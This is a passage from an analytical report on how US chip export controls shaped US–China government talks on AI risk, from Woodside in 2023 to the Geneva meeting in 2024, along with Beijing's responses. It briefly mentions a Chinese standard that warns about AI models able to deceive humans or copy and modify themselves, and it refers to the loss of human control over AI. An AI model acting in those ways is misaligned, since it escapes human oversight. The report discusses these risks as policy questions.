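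The exchange shows that the two governments could discuss the controls without bargaining over them, though such a discussion offers little to the side that wants a change. Chinese officials could learn how the rules worked and complain about them, but attending would not get the rules changed. A government that keeps attending under those conditions probably has some other reason, such as helping its companies avoid penalties or keeping the wider relationship calm.

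Washington made the same distinction in the meetings on AI. According to the White House, Biden agreed to the talks at Woodside and also defended keeping advanced US technology from being used against American security. Martina and Hunnicutt reported that before the Geneva meeting, a senior official refused to negotiate over technology protection and also ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research.

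The second restriction, which ruled out technical collaboration, protected Washington's lead but probably limited the talks more than the first did. The two delegations could leave out chips and still discuss whether AI might help someone build a weapon. But much of AI safety is technical, such as testing whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards can withstand an attack. Countries can compare methods for this without handing over a model or teaching anyone to build one, but the boundary is blurry because developers can also use a good test of a dangerous ability to learn what their model can do.

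The administration separated chip controls from AI risk on the agenda, but much less in its choice of officials. Martina and Hunnicutt named Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council as one of the two officials who would lead the American side in Geneva. In his interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan counted Chhabra among the small White House group that had pushed for the chip controls. This had a practical advantage, since Chhabra knew exactly what he could not concede. But a Chinese delegate who wanted to believe that AI safety and the chip controls were separate matters would have been talking to one of the officials behind the controls.

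### Does a lead buy time for safety?

A more ambitious way to reconcile the two policies is to argue that the chip controls themselves make AI safer. Suppose American developers are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. They could spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be first. If they were only two months ahead, the same testing would leave them four months behind, and they would be tempted to skip it. Chip controls that lengthen the lead would give developers more time to be careful.

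Buchanan comes close to making this argument. He told ChinaTalk that the best defense of the compute lead is that "it buys us time", and that the country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. But he wanted to use the time to get advanced AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used to better effect in the Second. He wanted the fear of a similar defeat to push American agencies to move faster. ChinaTalk introduced the interview by saying that, in his view, the lead buys "time, not safety". Sullivan's speeches from 2022 to 2024 also argued for a lead on national security grounds. So there is little evidence that the safety version of the argument drove the policy.

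The argument could still be correct, but only if a lead in chips becomes a lead in AI, and Sullivan conceded to The Wire China that this part of the story was "yet to be fully written". Someone also has to use that lead to make AI safer. Individual companies decide when to release their models, and Sullivan's own 2026 article points out that many American companies are competing with each other. A company six weeks ahead of its nearest American rival gains little extra time for safety from the country being a year ahead of China. The government could make all of them wait, but the Biden administration relied on voluntary standards and an executive order, neither of which required companies to delay a release for safety.

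The aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" makes this harder still. Time spent on safety tests shortens the lead, so a government that takes the aim literally should never accept the delay. In practice, governments balance several aims, but officials who have told the public that the country must stay as far ahead as it can will struggle to explain why its best developers should now slow down.

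The main objection to this argument is that a country in the lead speeds up when it feels pursued. By restricting a rival's chips, a government signals that there is a race and that it is worth winning. Developers can then cite the rival as a reason to skip precautions, even when it is some way behind. I don't think this objection is decisive, because without the controls the rival would have more compute and the gap would be smaller, which could make American developers hurry even more. The controls might both lengthen the American lead and make people more anxious about losing it. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that officials' statements don't settle.

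The other half of the objection is that a government that is behind has reason to distrust proposals to slow down, since a joint pause would keep it in second place. It may also fear that technical exchanges would reveal how far behind it is. On the other hand, the weaker party often has the most to gain from rules that bind the stronger one. But Washington was not offering to limit American AI in exchange for anything, so this incentive for China to cooperate was weak.

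A country can also share its rival's worries about AI regardless of which of them is ahead. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, which they collected in April 2024, eighteen months into the chip controls. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy, and strong overlap on some, such as the lack of transparency toward users. They left out international declarations to capture what each country was telling its own people. This is decent evidence that the two countries still had common concerns under the controls, but much weaker evidence that they were willing to make deals, because a government can regulate unreliable AI at home and still see no point in discussing it with a rival.

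### The Cold War precedent

The United States had combined an embargo with risk reduction before. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies coordinated restrictions on trade with communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, including computers. During the same decades, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, limited their long-range missiles in 1972, and agreed to eliminate a class of shorter-range missiles in 1987. The 1987 treaty came in the same year as a scandal over Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company that had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools for making submarine propellers. Siddiqui and colleagues cite US–Soviet cooperation on preventing accidental nuclear detonations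 as evidence that rivals can work together on a technology they are competing over.

So an embargo does not rule out agreements about dangerous weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union did not always keep arms control separate from their other disputes. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter restricted grain and technology sales and asked the Senate to delay its vote on a new missile treaty. In November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles when new American ones began arriving in West Germany, and they returned in 1985. Moscow had negotiated under the CoCom embargo for twenty years, so the walkout was a response to the missile deployment rather than to export controls.

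Chips are much closer to those missiles than to most of what CoCom restricted, because they are an input to the technology that the AI risk talks were about. CoCom did cover nuclear items and computers useful for designing weapons. But the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949 and had an arsenal roughly comparable to America's by the time of the 1972 agreements. The embargo made some Soviet weapons harder to build, but it did not determine whether Moscow had weapons to bargain with. With the chip controls, Washington was trying to keep China from reaching the American level in AI while inviting it to discuss the dangers of AI at that level.

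A closer parallel may be the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have stopped its weapons program while the United States still had a monopoly. China was in a stronger position in 2024, since Chinese companies were already building capable AI models, but the comparison shows why a country that is behind might see a safety proposal as a proposal to stay behind.

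Whether two governments can discuss AI risk without discussing chips depends on the topic. They can agree that humans should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons without discussing who may buy which processor. They could hardly agree to limit the largest training runs without discussing chips, because they would have to count them. Sullivan's 2026 article describes another difficulty, which arms controllers did not face to the same degree. Inspectors can tell a nuclear power station from a bomb fairly reliably, but the same AI model can help with both medical research and killing people. Export controls on AI chips therefore cannot exempt civilian AI in the way that nuclear controls can exempt power stations.

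Nuclear diplomacy eventually used issue linkage to reach a bargain with countries that were behind in nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed others to help them get it. An equivalent for AI would have offered Chinese developers some access to advanced chips in exchange for safeguards that Washington could check. The Biden administration had ruled out such a trade before the delegations met in Geneva.

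## How did Beijing read the combination?

The Chinese government objected to the chip controls before Washington had agreed to any AI risk talks, and it repeated those objections afterwards. It accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's economy. Chinese scholars and state media also argued that Washington was making cooperation on AI governance harder by trying to suppress China's AI industry.

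### The official objections

On October 8, 2022, the day after BIS issued its first package of controls, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told a reporter that Washington was abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", and that the measures would hurt American companies without holding China back (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, 2022). Six days later she put the objection in its standard form, accusing Washington of an "overstretching of the national security concept" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*, 2022). Officials who use this phrase accept that a government may protect its security but deny that security is the real reason for the chip controls.

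The wording barely changed over the next two years. After the October 2023 package, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing the concept of national security and of "unilateral bullying" (Global Times, *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls*, 2023). It also called on Washington to remove the controls altogether (China Daily, *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China*, 2023). When BIS issued the December 2024 package, soon after the Lima meeting, the ministry added that the United States "talks one way and acts another" (Global Times, *US talks one way and acts another*, 2024). Four Chinese industry associations, including those for semiconductors and cars, urged companies to be cautious about buying American chips (Global Times).

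The accusation of overstretching has some merit, since BIS had conceded that some of the restricted work might have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. But the Foreign Ministry did not address the cases that worried Washington most, such as the military university that BIS had found using American processors in its supercomputers. China also justifies its own export controls on national security grounds, so the two governments disagree less about the principle than about how broadly it should apply and who should be hurt by it.

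Xi made a broader complaint at Woodside. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), he told Biden that China's development depends on innovation, so stifling its technological progress would "deprive the Chinese people of their right to development". The United Nations (UN) General Assembly declared development a human right in 1986, and the United States cast the only vote against. If development is a right, withholding the means to achieve it is wrong even when a government has a security reason for each item it restricts, so narrowing an overly broad rule would not resolve Xi's complaint.

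Xi's view that the controls were aimed at China's growth as a whole is also the Chinese answer to Sullivan's defense that they touched only a small fraction of trade. Xi added that external forces would not stop that growth, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls were depriving his people of it. He may have meant that the controls would slow China without stopping it.

### Why safety proposals looked suspect

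In the same Woodside readout, the Foreign Ministry listed AI among the fields in which the two countries should cooperate, and it did not describe American concern about AI safety as a trick. Chinese commentators were more suspicious of American motives after the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, told the state newspaper Global Times that the United States tends to "weaponize AI" to keep its advantage and suppress China's development (*China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024). In the same article, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, said Washington distrusts Chinese AI because it sees the technology as an area of strategic competition.

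The article also cited a Reuters report that the Biden administration was planning "guardrails" around the most advanced AI models to keep China from getting them. American diplomats had been using the same word for arrangements to stop competition from turning into conflict. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that both kinds of guardrails were ways of restricting China.

Congress gave further grounds for this suspicion on May 8, six days before the Geneva meeting, when House members introduced a bill to let the Commerce Department restrict exports of AI systems, including model weights. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) quotes Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. Zhu welcomed the Geneva talks as a way to reduce misunderstandings, but said that American "suppression and containment"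 had made them more difficult.

Global Times and China Daily are state media, so a scholar who writes for them is unlikely to defend the chip controls. The newsletter Geopolitechs is a better guide to what Chinese experts thought, because its author had taken part in several expert discussions of AI governance in the months before Geneva. The American participants mostly wanted to know whether China took seriously catastrophic risks such as AI that helps someone make biological weapons. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI, including how far American export controls and sanctions would go.

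Some of the Chinese experts also thought China was already ahead in regulation. Chinese companies had to watermark AI-generated content, check that their training data was legal and evaluate their models for safety. American companies had made voluntary commitments, and Biden's executive order on AI might not survive the 2024 election. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese government and Chinese companies therefore had little confidence that Washington intended to regulate AI or was able to. They had reason to fear that they would accept limits and their American competitors would not. American experts and companies feared the reverse, that Washington would tighten its rules while China stayed lax.

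Washington's choice of partners did not help cooperation with Beijing. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Wasil and Durgin note that the United States, Britain and several other countries had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, and that China was not part of it. China had not announced an institute of its own at the time, so it was not simply excluded. Still, in *Keeping the genie bottled* (2024), Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu, also of Tsinghua's center, ranked American alliance-building in technology among the main obstacles to cooperation, second only to the "small yards with high fences".

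### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Beijing also had its own proposal for governing AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced it on October 18, 2023, in a speech to a forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). BIS had tightened the chip controls the day before. The timing was probably a coincidence, since governments do not usually draft such a text overnight, but Beijing published its plan and its protest against the new chip rule on the same day.

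The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains much that American officials could have accepted. It calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI "always" under human control, and working together against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. It also urges major countries in particular to be prudent about military AI.

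Other passages apply directly to the chip controls without mentioning chips or the United States. Beijing says all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. It also wants developers to share knowledge and release AI technology on open-source terms, which suits China because it is trying to catch up.

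The Initiative shows why the two governments had trouble even agreeing on which issues to keep separate. Washington treated chips as a national security issue and AI risk as a matter for diplomacy. Beijing called for "equal emphasis on development and security" and treated access to the technology as part of AI governance. On that view, chip controls were a relevant topic for a meeting on AI risk.

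Beijing also made promises to countries with no leading AI companies. The Initiative calls for assistance to narrow the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it, gives developing countries a larger voice, and supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) attributes Beijing's preference for the UN partly to a desire to keep American companies and the US government from dominating the rules. The United States put more effort into the G7, a group of wealthy democracies that China does not belong to.

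China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, quickly followed up by asking for the Initiative to be circulated as a General Assembly document (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which called for a "non-discriminatory" environment. The United States supported it, and China had supported a US resolution on AI that March. The two governments could therefore agree on AI at the UN while the chip controls were in force, though such resolutions are not binding.

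Even sympathetic observers doubted that the UN could govern AI. Geopolitechs, whose author had practiced international law, pointed out that the UN had produced no treaty on cybersecurity or data governance in the decades since the internet began. Geopolitechs recommended supporting the UN's leading role while staying open to other channels. Beijing had already done this to some extent in November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risk at a summit that the British government organized outside the UN.

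### Restrictions on minerals

In public, Chinese officials mostly protested the chip controls. Their concrete response was to restrict exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers in other countries need.

| In force from | Measure | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2023 | Exporters need a license for gallium and germanium | All countries |
| December 1, 2023 | Exporters need a license for certain kinds of graphite | All countries |
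| September 15, 2024 | Exporters need a license for certain antimony products and superhard materials | All countries |
| December 3, 2024 | Ban, "in principle", on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials; stricter checks on graphite; ban on all dual-use exports for military users or uses | United States |
| November 2025 | China suspends the ban on the four materials and the stricter graphite checks until November 27, 2026 | United States |
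| November 28, 2026 | China extends the suspension to January 27, 2027 | United States |

Gallium and germanium go into semiconductors. Manufacturers use antimony mainly in flame retardants and lead-acid batteries, and superhard materials include synthetic diamond, according to Chemistry World. The 2023 license requirement was fairly mild, because exporters could still sell with approval. But it showed Washington that China could do more, and gave officials in Beijing a list of buyers.

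The ban came a day after the December 2024 chip package. The Commerce Ministry justified it by China's national security and international non-proliferation obligations, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). The ministry also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed Chinese-made goods on the list to an American buyer. The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian condemned American "long-arm jurisdiction", as China Daily reported. Beijing was now using a version of the method it condemned, although its claim was narrower. It covered goods made in China, while BIS also claimed authority over foreign goods made with American tools.

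The ban caused shortages in the United States, though some companies got supplies by routing shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). China's control over supply also varies by material. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but mines only 36 percent of the world's antimony, according to US government estimates for 2025 reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

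China suspended its ban on critical mineral exports after Xi and President Donald Trump reached a trade truce in late 2025, but it did not abolish its controls. Exporters still need licenses, and the ban on sales to the American military remains in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, made this point in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and noted that the latest extension of the suspension runs roughly as long as the tariff deal. Beijing can therefore bring the ban back if the truce fails.

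### A trap, or a bargaining position?

Chinese officials may have sincerely believed that American safety proposals were a trap meant to keep China behind the United States. Or they may have raised the chip controls in AI meetings mainly to get something in return for their cooperation.

There is good evidence that the resentment was real. Chinese officials made the complaint a year before Woodside, so they did not invent it for the AI talks. They also had grounds for it, since Sullivan had called for the largest possible lead and an official behind the controls was present in Geneva. The Chinese experts whom Geopolitechs describes raised the right to development in expert discussions, where they had less reason to perform for the public. However, scholars who advise a government may repeat its position anywhere.

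This evidence shows that Chinese officials and experts saw the chip controls as containment, but it is weaker evidence that they saw the AI risk talks the same way. Beijing agreed to the talks soon after the October 2023 chip rules. That is only weak evidence that it wasn't sure the talks were a trap, because it had little to lose by attending and attending had other benefits. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, the legal scholar Karman Lucero argued that both governments wanted the rest of the world to see them talking.

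The case for leverage begins with Beijing's requests. At Woodside, Xi followed his complaint with a request for "tangible steps" to lift the sanctions. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation tried to reverse the technology limits and proposed joint research and development, according to China-US Focus, which gives no source. The Foreign Ministry also put its North American affairs department in charge of the delegation, although its arms control department normally handles negotiations on global AI governance. Geopolitechs read this as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting chiefly as part of its relationship with Washington and might be linking AI governance to the chip dispute.

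Some outside commentators thought a deal was possible. An article in The Diplomat (2024) proposed that China could win access to advanced chips by credibly committing to AI safety, for example by spending heavily on safety research and on testing its models for dangerous behavior. It argued that this would remove many of Washington's reasons for the controls. But safer Chinese models would not have addressed BIS's main concerns, which were China's military and the American technological lead. The article conceded that Washington might refuse anyway, since Biden had raised tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles and other goods on the day of the Geneva talks.

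Beijing made little effort, if any, to use the AI talks as leverage. The Woodside readout includes both Xi's complaint and his agreement to the talks, but does not make either conditional on the other. The minerals were a much stronger tool because Beijing could withhold something American companies needed immediately, whereas the Biden administration had already said that it would not relax chip controls in exchange for progress on AI risk.

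The two explanations are also compatible. Chinese officials probably believed most of what they said about containment and also saw no reason to stop saying it in a meeting that Washington wanted. It is least certain whether they thought the risks themselves were an American pretext, but much Chinese writing about AI suggests they did not.

### Chinese arguments for keeping safety separate

Some of China's best-known computer scientists had their own reasons to worry about AI. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI signed statements with Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 meetings. Wasil and Durgin quote several of these statements. In 2023 the signatories asked governments to define "red lines" that, if crossed, would require developers to shut down a system immediately, and leading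 developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. In 2024 they compared the need for coordination to the scientific and government contacts that helped prevent nuclear war. Because those Cold War contacts took place between rivals, the comparison amounts to an argument for compartmentalization.

In 2024, a national committee that writes information security standards also told providers of generative AI to be cautious with any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. Most of the committee's other requirements quoted by Wasil and Durgin concern political content, such as material that might undermine the socialist system. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats, so their collection shows that such views existed in China but not how common they were. Researchers who had studied China's AI safety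 work told the Carnegie Council (2024) that the country was more invested in reducing AI risk than many people in the West assumed, and that coordination was therefore more feasible.

The foreign policy scholars at Tsinghua wrote less about extreme risks than about how the two governments could keep talking. Sun and Zhang expected no loosening of the chip controls in the short term but still recommended regular talks that could outlast the 2024 election, small-scale cooperation in areas of common concern, and teams to assess and manage risks. They also suggested adding AI to existing talks on subjects where the two countries agreed, such as climate and narcotics. None of this required Washington to change the controls first. In *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (2024), Yanzi Xu and Sun also wanted to involve non-governmental groups, which would have helped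 protect the contacts when official relations were bad.

Geopolitechs suggested dividing AI risk into categories. Governments could discuss AI weapons, and the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, through existing arms control bodies or new ones. Ethics and ordinary product safety affect companies' profits much more directly, so it proposed starting with voluntary principles for those issues. This division would have separated the gravest risks from the commercial dispute, but Geopolitechs also held that researchers still needed to prove that such risks existed. A government that shared this doubt would have felt little urgency to set the chip dispute aside.

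Similar arguments for narrow cooperation returned when the two governments agreed to resume AI talks in 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supported sharing model-testing methods and accident reports but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that Washington set alone, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

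## What did Woodside agree, and what happened in Geneva?

At Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI, but from the first day the two sides described the purpose of the talks differently. Six months later, about nine officials from each side met in Geneva for seven hours. They issued no joint statement and announced no date for another meeting. Most of what is publicly known about the conversation comes from American participants, who have since complained that the Chinese delegation wanted to talk about export controls rather than dangerous AI.

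### One agreement, two versions

According to the White House, the two leaders saw a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. In the Chinese version, reported in Global Times' *China-US San Francisco summit concludes, agreeing on enhancing cooperation on AI* (2023), they agreed to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation in various fields". The list of fields starts with an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, followed by a working group on drug control. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the agreement in a single sentence about setting up government talks on AI. Neither Chinese description of the agreement mentions risk or safety.

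Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, noted within a day that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. The difference may not mean much, because a list of outcomes has to be brief. But access to chips fits much more easily into a dialogue on "AI" than into one on the risks of advanced AI. The two governments could therefore go to the same meeting expecting to discuss different subjects, each believing that it was keeping to what the leaders had agreed.

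The American text also contained few practical details. The White House named two existing sets of military talks that would resume, along with telephone calls between regional commanders, and announced a working group on illegal drugs. The text had only one sentence on AI, which didn't specify a forum, officials or a date.

In the same document, the White House reported that Biden had defended American technology controls and promised to apply them "without unduly limiting trade and investment". It also reported that the leaders had left export control enforcement to lower-level consultations. Xi wanted more than consultations on enforcement. He asked for an "equal, fair and nondiscriminatory environment" for Chinese businesses (Cao, 2023, *Summit meeting between Xi, Biden sees candid talks*), which he could get only if Washington changed the rules themselves.

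Sullivan later told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, had prepared the proposal for AI talks together and put it to the two presidents. Wang was both foreign minister and the Communist Party's top foreign policy official. They met in Washington in late October 2023, about ten days after BIS tightened the chip rules, and probably discussed the proposal there. If so, Beijing was helping to arrange AI talks while publicly protesting the new rules.

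### Bletchley, two weeks earlier

Earlier that month, China had attended a summit on AI safety that the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or developers fail to keep them under control.

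Chinese officials in Geneva reportedly treated the loss of control over AI as an academic question, although their government had signed a declaration at Bletchley raising that concern six months earlier. There are a few possible explanations. A declaration signed by 28 countries requires little of each government, and nobody at Bletchley was asking China to discuss the subject alone with its main rival. China also sent different people to the two meetings.

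Huang and colleagues report that the Ministry of Science and Technology led the Chinese delegation at Bletchley. They contrast it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had written most of the country's AI regulations and was the lead author of the Global AI Governance Initiative. China's top leaders had sent mixed signals about which of the two would represent the country abroad, and Sheehan, who wrote the passage on AI, advised Washington to track their rivalry. The Foreign Ministry led the delegation in Geneva, so American officials who wanted to build on Bletchley had to work with a different ministry. In just under seven months, three different parts of the Chinese state had each led a major international step on AI.

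Sheehan also advised exchanging information and good practice before trying for binding agreements. He reasoned that domestic rules in each country would constrain AI developers more than any treaty between the two. He pointed to Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, and to China's regulations and technical standards. Washington's plans for Geneva were close to what he recommended.

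### Six months of preparation

Sullivan and Wang discussed AI again in Bangkok on January 26 and 27, 2024, in meetings that lasted more than 12 hours. A senior American official briefed reporters afterwards. The White House transcript, *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024), shows that AI was lagging behind the other Woodside agreements. The most senior American general had spoken to his Chinese counterpart by video on December 21, defense officials had met in early January, and the drug working group was due to start on January 30. On AI, the official said only that the two governments expected to hold a dialogue in the spring. This was partly because the military and drug talks were restarting after a break, with officials who knew the subject, while the two governments had never held official talks on AI risk.

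Sullivan also defended the chip controls at the Bangkok meeting, telling Wang that the United States would keep its "small yard, high fence". The two sides left further discussion of the restrictions to economic officials such as Raimondo and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen. Although the controls and the plans for AI talks came up in the same conversation, Wang did not withdraw from the talks. In Beijing that April, he and Blinken confirmed that the AI meeting would take place.

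In the months after Woodside, American and Chinese officials discussed the agenda and goals for the AI meeting several times, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024). The United States also consulted its allies and hoped to give the Chinese delegation a "unified message" from them.

Shortly before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they wanted to compare how the two governments defined "risk" and "safety". *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) reported that each side would also explain its domestic policies and its views on international governance, and that the officials expected no joint statement. The plan was cautious but sensible for a first meeting, because two governments can agree that AI safety is important while meaning different things by it. One might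 mean preventing a model from escaping human control, and the other might mean preventing a chatbot from producing illegal content.

One of the American officials also told reporters that China was deploying AI in civilian and military work "in many cases in ways that we believe undermines" American and allied security. The delegation would raise this in Geneva (NY1). Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took the remarks as a sign that American hardliners would not change their attitude, the Global Times reported.

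The governments then announced the meeting in different terms, much as they had at Woodside. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described a planned exchange on how each side understood and sought to address "the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese Foreign Ministry said both sides had agreed on three subjects: the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

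Export controls fit under "other issues of respective concern". Washington did not use that phrase in its announcement, but an American official who briefed reporters had described the talks as a chance to communicate directly on "respective areas of concern". A Chinese protest about the chip rules was therefore within the agenda that both governments had at least loosely accepted. The Americans could reasonably object if the protest took up most of the day, but they had little reason to be surprised by it.

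### Seven hours in a hotel

The delegations met at a Geneva hotel on May 14, 2024. The Japan Times reported that they talked for seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side. That is long for a first meeting, though Sullivan and Wang had spent much longer in Bangkok. Both delegations presented their governments' policies, and interpretation probably took up part of the time, so the officials could not have discussed more than a few subjects in much technical detail.

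Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research school, describes them as "mid-level officials". They could explain their governments' positions but would have needed permission from above to change them.

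Each government published its own summary afterwards. Both governments called the talks constructive and said the delegations had described how their governments handle AI risk and discussed the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. The White House began its list of American points with sustainable development in "developing and developed countries alike", a theme that Beijing had been pressing for months. The American delegation then argued that countries would get these benefits only if AI systems were "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

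Beyond this, each side mostly reported its own points. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was willing to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards. Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese summary, found "very limited consensus" in it and no material outcome.

Both governments also kept their complaints vague. Keaten and Chan pointed out that the American spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, did not explain what Chinese misuse of AI she meant. Beijing protested against American restrictions "in the field of artificial intelligence" without mentioning chips. The chip controls were surely the main target, but Biden had also signed an order in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, so the protest may have covered both.

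The strength of the protest is harder to judge than the English versions suggest. China took a "stern stance" according to Geopolitechs, a "firm stance" according to the Global Times, and a "solemn position" according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government put on its website. All three translate a stock phrase that Chinese diplomats use for formal objections. The phrase is good evidence that the delegation formally objected, but it doesn't show how long the delegation spent doing so.

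Neither government's summary mentions nuclear weapons, biological weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer, so they probably discussed at least one of these subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the meeting as focused on military uses of AI. Nothing in either government's announcement or summary supports that description, although governments sometimes keep military subjects out of their public statements.

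The delegations also did not agree on what to do next, as far as the summaries show. The White House said that the United States "affirmed the need to maintain open lines of communication", but did not attribute this to China. The Chinese summary attributes one commitment to both sides, to carry out the consensus that Biden and Xi had reached in San Francisco. Since that consensus included the AI dialogue, this was in a sense a promise to continue it, but with no date, place or list of tasks. China also called the meeting the "first" of an intergovernmental dialogue, and Xu and Yang reported a week later that experts saw it as a new platform where the two countries could learn from each other's regulation. The two governments held no second meeting of the dialogue during Biden's term.

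The meeting produced an exchange of views, which was all American officials had promised. Writing for RSIS, Manoj Harjani considered even that a useful precedent when relations were so tense. But he doubted that the two governments could ever fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of their relationship, and he expected the chip controls to remain a sore point in any later round.

### What the Americans remember

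Later accounts are much more critical than the summaries. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times published the recollections of four people who attended the talks. They said the American delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. The Chinese officials dismissed concerns about runaway AI as "almost theoretical" and soon turned to export controls, which they saw as another American attempt to hold China back.

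Center gave a similar account in a September 2026 radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. He recalled that the delegations had met to try to frame an agenda. In his view, the Americans took that task seriously, while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" and followed their standard diplomatic playbook. He also remembered them as professional and courteous. Both governments called the talks constructive, which is consistent with his account because diplomats can use that word for a polite meeting that made no progress.

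Sullivan is more positive. In his January 2026 article, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says that both sides "did manage to identify critical areas of risk that required further work". He doesn't name the areas, and neither government listed any in 2024. Sullivan was not one of the leaders in Geneva and presumably relied on his staff's reports. His claim is still compatible with their accounts, because the delegations could have drawn up a list of topics and also argued about chips.

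*MAD problem*, a news article from May 2026, gives an account that is harder to fit with the others. It cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips (*MAD problem* (2026)). If this is accurate, it was a clear case of issue linkage. The Los Angeles Times's sources describe a milder response, in which the Chinese delegates did discuss the American concerns but found them theoretical and unconvincing, and preferred to talk about something else.

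The milder version is more likely. Both governments reported an exchange of views on AI risk, and Sullivan's claim about areas for further work would make no sense if one side had refused to discuss them. A seven-hour meeting is also hard to explain if one side refused to talk. There may still have been a narrower refusal than the article suggests. Chinese officials might have described their general approach to safety, then declined to go into detail or plan joint work while the controls were in place. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that a deal of "chips for safety" was rejected in 2024. This suggests that someone had raised the idea, though he doesn't say who, or whether it happened in Geneva.

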